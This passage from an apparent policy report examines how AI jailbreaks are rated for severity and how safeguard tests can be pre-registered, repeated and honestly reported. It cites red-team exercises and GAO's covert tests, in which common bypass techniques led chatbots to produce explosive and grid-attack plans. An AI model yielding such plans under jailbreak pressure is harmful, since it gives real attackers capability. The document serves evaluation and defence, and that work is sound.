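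A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is assessed. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but today it scores zero because every scanner detects it. According to SecurityBrief UK's summary, a jailbreak is severe only if it offers something attackers can't easily get elsewhere or saves them a lot of skill, time or money on a harmful task.

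Scoring the finder and the later user separately is better than giving a single number of hours. The UK institute's automated attack took specialists months to develop, so it would score low on discoverability, but someone with the finished tool might find it easy to use. Adding the scores hides some of this difference, because a low discoverability score partly cancels a high score elsewhere. As with Common Criteria points, the total would change if the tool leaked, even though the safeguard stayed the same. The scale therefore works better for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak than for judging how much effort a safeguard withstands.

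The scale's treatment of secrecy also creates a conflict of interest. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on discoverability. This makes sense for setting priorities, since a secret flaw is less urgent than a public one. But a company can therefore lower a jailbreak's severity rating by getting its finder to sign a confidentiality agreement, even though somebody else may discover the same technique independently.

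If, as Anthropic says, the Amazon technique added nothing to what other models offered, it would probably rate CJS-0 however easy it was to use. That rating is defensible, but Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which such a rating would have helped the company. The ban on lowering the final level partly protects against lenient grading, but a lenient grader could still choose low scores for the four criteria.

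In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system resembles the standard scores for software vulnerabilities and covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale would make ratings easier to compare across companies, but each company could still grade itself generously. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and having companies publish how often they overrule the expert.

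### Checks before and during a test

The simplest check is to fix the attacker profile, budget and pass mark before testing begins. Suppose the chemistry company planned to require 60 hours, then learned that its filter had lasted 46 and lowered the requirement to 40, claiming that this was more realistic. A dated plan would expose the change. UK AISI's steps put the requirements before the evidence, but this helps outsiders only if they can verify the order. A company that wants to keep its plan private could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone can recompute once the plan is released to confirm that the text hasn't changed. It should publish only one hash, because a company that had hashed ten plans could later reveal whichever suited it.

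Results at several budgets would show how close a system came to failing. Anthropic's system cards report these for prompt injection, but many published scores cover only one budget. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by a security company, gives each model's chance of failing on a single attempt. For jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. Like OpenAI's averages for GPT-5.6, these rates don't reliably predict how often repeated attempts would succeed. Ten independent attempts could succeed up to 13% of the time against Astra and as little as 5.7% against Neon, so the scores don't show which model would better resist a more persistent attacker.

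Testers should also record the attacks they tried and abandoned. Suppose a company hires five red teams, and each independently has a 50% chance of breaking its filter. The chance that all five fail is only 3%, but the chance that at least one fails is 97%. If the company can choose to publish only that team's report, it can almost always make its filter look secure. Outside testers can be selective too, such as by reporting only the models they broke. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, which would prevent selective reporting within its own tests, but readers still depend on its choice of attacks.

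### Repetition by people with different interests

Several groups now test models without relying on the developer's choice of attacker. AI4I tried four families of automated attack on Anthropic's models. According to *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, it checked every apparent success with the same five judge models and required at least four to agree. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of common adversarial techniques. The index also measures whether models still answer harmless requests, so a developer can't score well just by making its model refuse everything. Because these projects use new attacks and judges, they can reveal when a verdict depended on one tester's choices, but when two results differ, it may be unclear which choice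 was responsible.

Government testers sometimes get much deeper access. According to CyberScoop, in 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI access to prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without safeguards, internal policy guidance and its monitoring models. Outsiders can't match that access, but UK AISI depends on OpenAI to grant it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how staff used common bypass techniques on the chatbots. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot produced a feasible plan for an attack with explosives or on the electrical grid. GAO assessed the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

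GAO's staff worked covertly, so they lacked two advantages that red teams often have over real attackers. They had no special information from the companies, and they had to deal with measures such as refusals and suspended accounts. But 12 hours isn't a general estimate of how long these safeguards last. GAO gave each chatbot only one of two scenarios, and it notes that the time depends on the topic and the user's experience. It set out to show how people could misuse the products, so it didn't calculate a success rate, and it doesn't reveal which chatbot produced which plan. The result is consistent with UK AISI's finding that a model can resist biological misuse for hours and other harmful requests for only minutes.

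### Comparing the assumptions with real attacks

None of these tests shows whether the assumed attacker resembles real attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Those reports make organised attackers harder to dismiss as unrealistic, but they don't show how much effort such groups are willing to put in.

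Developers may have better evidence in their own records. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It could use these records to estimate how long people keep trying after being blocked, which is one of the least certain inputs to a risk estimate. If a tenth of suspicious users continued past forty hours, the chemistry company's budget would look too small for a similar product.

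Such data would need careful interpretation, because many people who trigger a filter are curious or have a legitimate purpose, and a determined attacker may switch accounts or move to another company's model. Thirty days of records would also miss much of a hobbyist's effort over a winter, unless the company kept suspicious conversations for longer. Even so, experts could check their guesses against a rough measurement of persistence.

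### What can stay secret

Some secrecy protects the public. A working jailbreak could help criminals until the developer fixes it, and the harmful answers it produced can stay dangerous afterwards. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in models' training data. A company also has good reason to hide exactly how many blocked messages lead to a suspension.

The same reasons don't justify hiding the attacker profile, the budget, the number of attempts or the pass mark. A customer can't interpret a pass without these details, and a criminal gains little from learning that a company tested its filter against a graduate with forty hours and $500. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, similarly argues that evaluators should disclose the limitations of their results and not present a score as a complete measure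 of risk.

Current confidentiality agreements often cover more than dangerous details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and that OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. After the June dispute, however, Anthropic set up a programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no such agreement. Researchers can publish after coordinating the timing with the company, and they can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

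Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to protect full prompts and harmful outputs, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They point to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

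Jailbreaks may be harder to fix than ordinary software flaws, which would make a short waiting period risky. Google takes this view and says solutions need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's new filter for the Amazon technique took less than three weeks, which supports their view in that case, but a universal jailbreak could take longer to fix.

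A government or company might have a good reason to keep even the attacker profile secret. An independent auditor with full access could then confirm that the profile was written before the test, that the results cover more than one budget, and that the published summary includes the attacks that worked.
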